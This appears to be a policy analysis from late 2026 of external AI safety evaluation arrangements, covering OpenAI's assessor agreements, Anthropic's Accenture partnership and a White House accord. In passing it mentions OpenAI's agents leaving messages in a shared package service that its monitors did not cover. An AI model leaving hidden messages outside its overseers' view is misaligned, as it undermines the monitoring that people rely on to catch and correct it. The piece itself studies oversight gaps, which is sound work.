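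Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A rule like this is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a trade secret. But if an engineer said that staff routinely ignored one monitor's alerts, Apollo would need the alert records to establish this itself, and OpenAI can withhold records for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The rule will do much less harm if Apollo can usually get the records it asks for.

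EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo can at least describe these conditions publicly, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. An inconclusive report would still be useful to the board if it explained which evidence was missing.

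### How far the access falls short

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessment team's members and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

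Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, says that in his last week there he saw outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and "nobody had a good answer". His dispute with the company gives him a reason to be critical, but the published terms support his main point.

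OpenAI responds that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also has reason to worry about secrets, since assessors may later work with a competitor. Checking them for conflicts of interest and setting a waiting period before they join a rival would address much of that concern without limiting whom they may interview.

More access would not solve everything. METR and Redwood had so much material for their study of the July incident that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Six people from Apollo could face the same problem.

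### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose a much larger firm, the consulting company Accenture. Under a partnership announced on 18 September, Accenture will provide embedded evaluators through its AI business, Faculty, to test models and safeguards and assess alignment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises the evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" and says they can speak directly to staff, follow decisions about building and deploying models, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

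Anthropic's promise of employee-level access is broader on paper than anything in OpenAI's four agreements, but such promises tend to look more generous before anyone has asked for a particular document. Anthropic also says that many details are undecided, which makes its promise hard to compare with terms that OpenAI's assessors have already negotiated.

The main objection is that Anthropic is paying its own evaluator. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee could meet the payment condition, although an evaluator that hopes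 to renew a large contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The condition on other business looks harder for Accenture to meet, because it helps businesses and governments deploy AI and so may want other work from the developers it evaluates.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic conceded the problem with this funding in its announcement. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources". The agreement is not exclusive, and Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds.

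This is a fair answer for the first few months, provided the other evaluators arrive. Companies normally pay the firms that audit their accounts, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an evaluator. But those auditors follow established standards, and Anthropic accepts that no such standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

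### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit quotes him calling the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary and has no legal force, whereas Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028.

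An external auditor of internal controls, reporting to a board committee, could examine how a developer manages risk across all its teams if the company defines the auditor's job broadly enough. OpenAI says its agreements with four assessors support its commitments under the accord, in which it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted by ITPro. Yet each assessor has a limited assignment, and nobody has the job of combining their results into a judgement on OpenAI's controls as a whole. A board committee could ask for such a judgement. OpenAI already has a suitable committee, so in its case the auditor's assignment matters more than the requirement for a committee.

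### Which assessor would find a shared fault

Jobs from several teams used the package service where OpenAI's agents left messages in June, so it offers a practical test of the assessors' scope. METR's assessment of one training run might uncover messages that agents left during that run, but its records would not show which other teams used the service. Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire is looking inside models during training, so neither would have much reason to examine the service. Apollo would have a better chance if the models it may study were working in several teams. Accenture might find a similar fault at Anthropic if its evaluators can follow how the company operates, but they would probably miss it if they tested models one at a time.

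A system-level internal audit would be most likely to find it, because auditors could start with the service and trace every job that used it. The METR and Redwood pilot was the closest outside equivalent. A wider version could have shown that OpenAI was not monitoring the evaluations that used the service.

By early December 2026, none of the four assessors appears to have published findings under the November agreements, nor does Accenture appear to have published any under its agreement with Anthropic. Transluce was just starting. METR and OpenAI had not yet settled the scope of their second assessment, so they could still include shared systems. OpenAI could give METR the Control Room register of research jobs and let METR choose one shared service, trace every team that depends on it, and check whether the monitors covered those teams' work.
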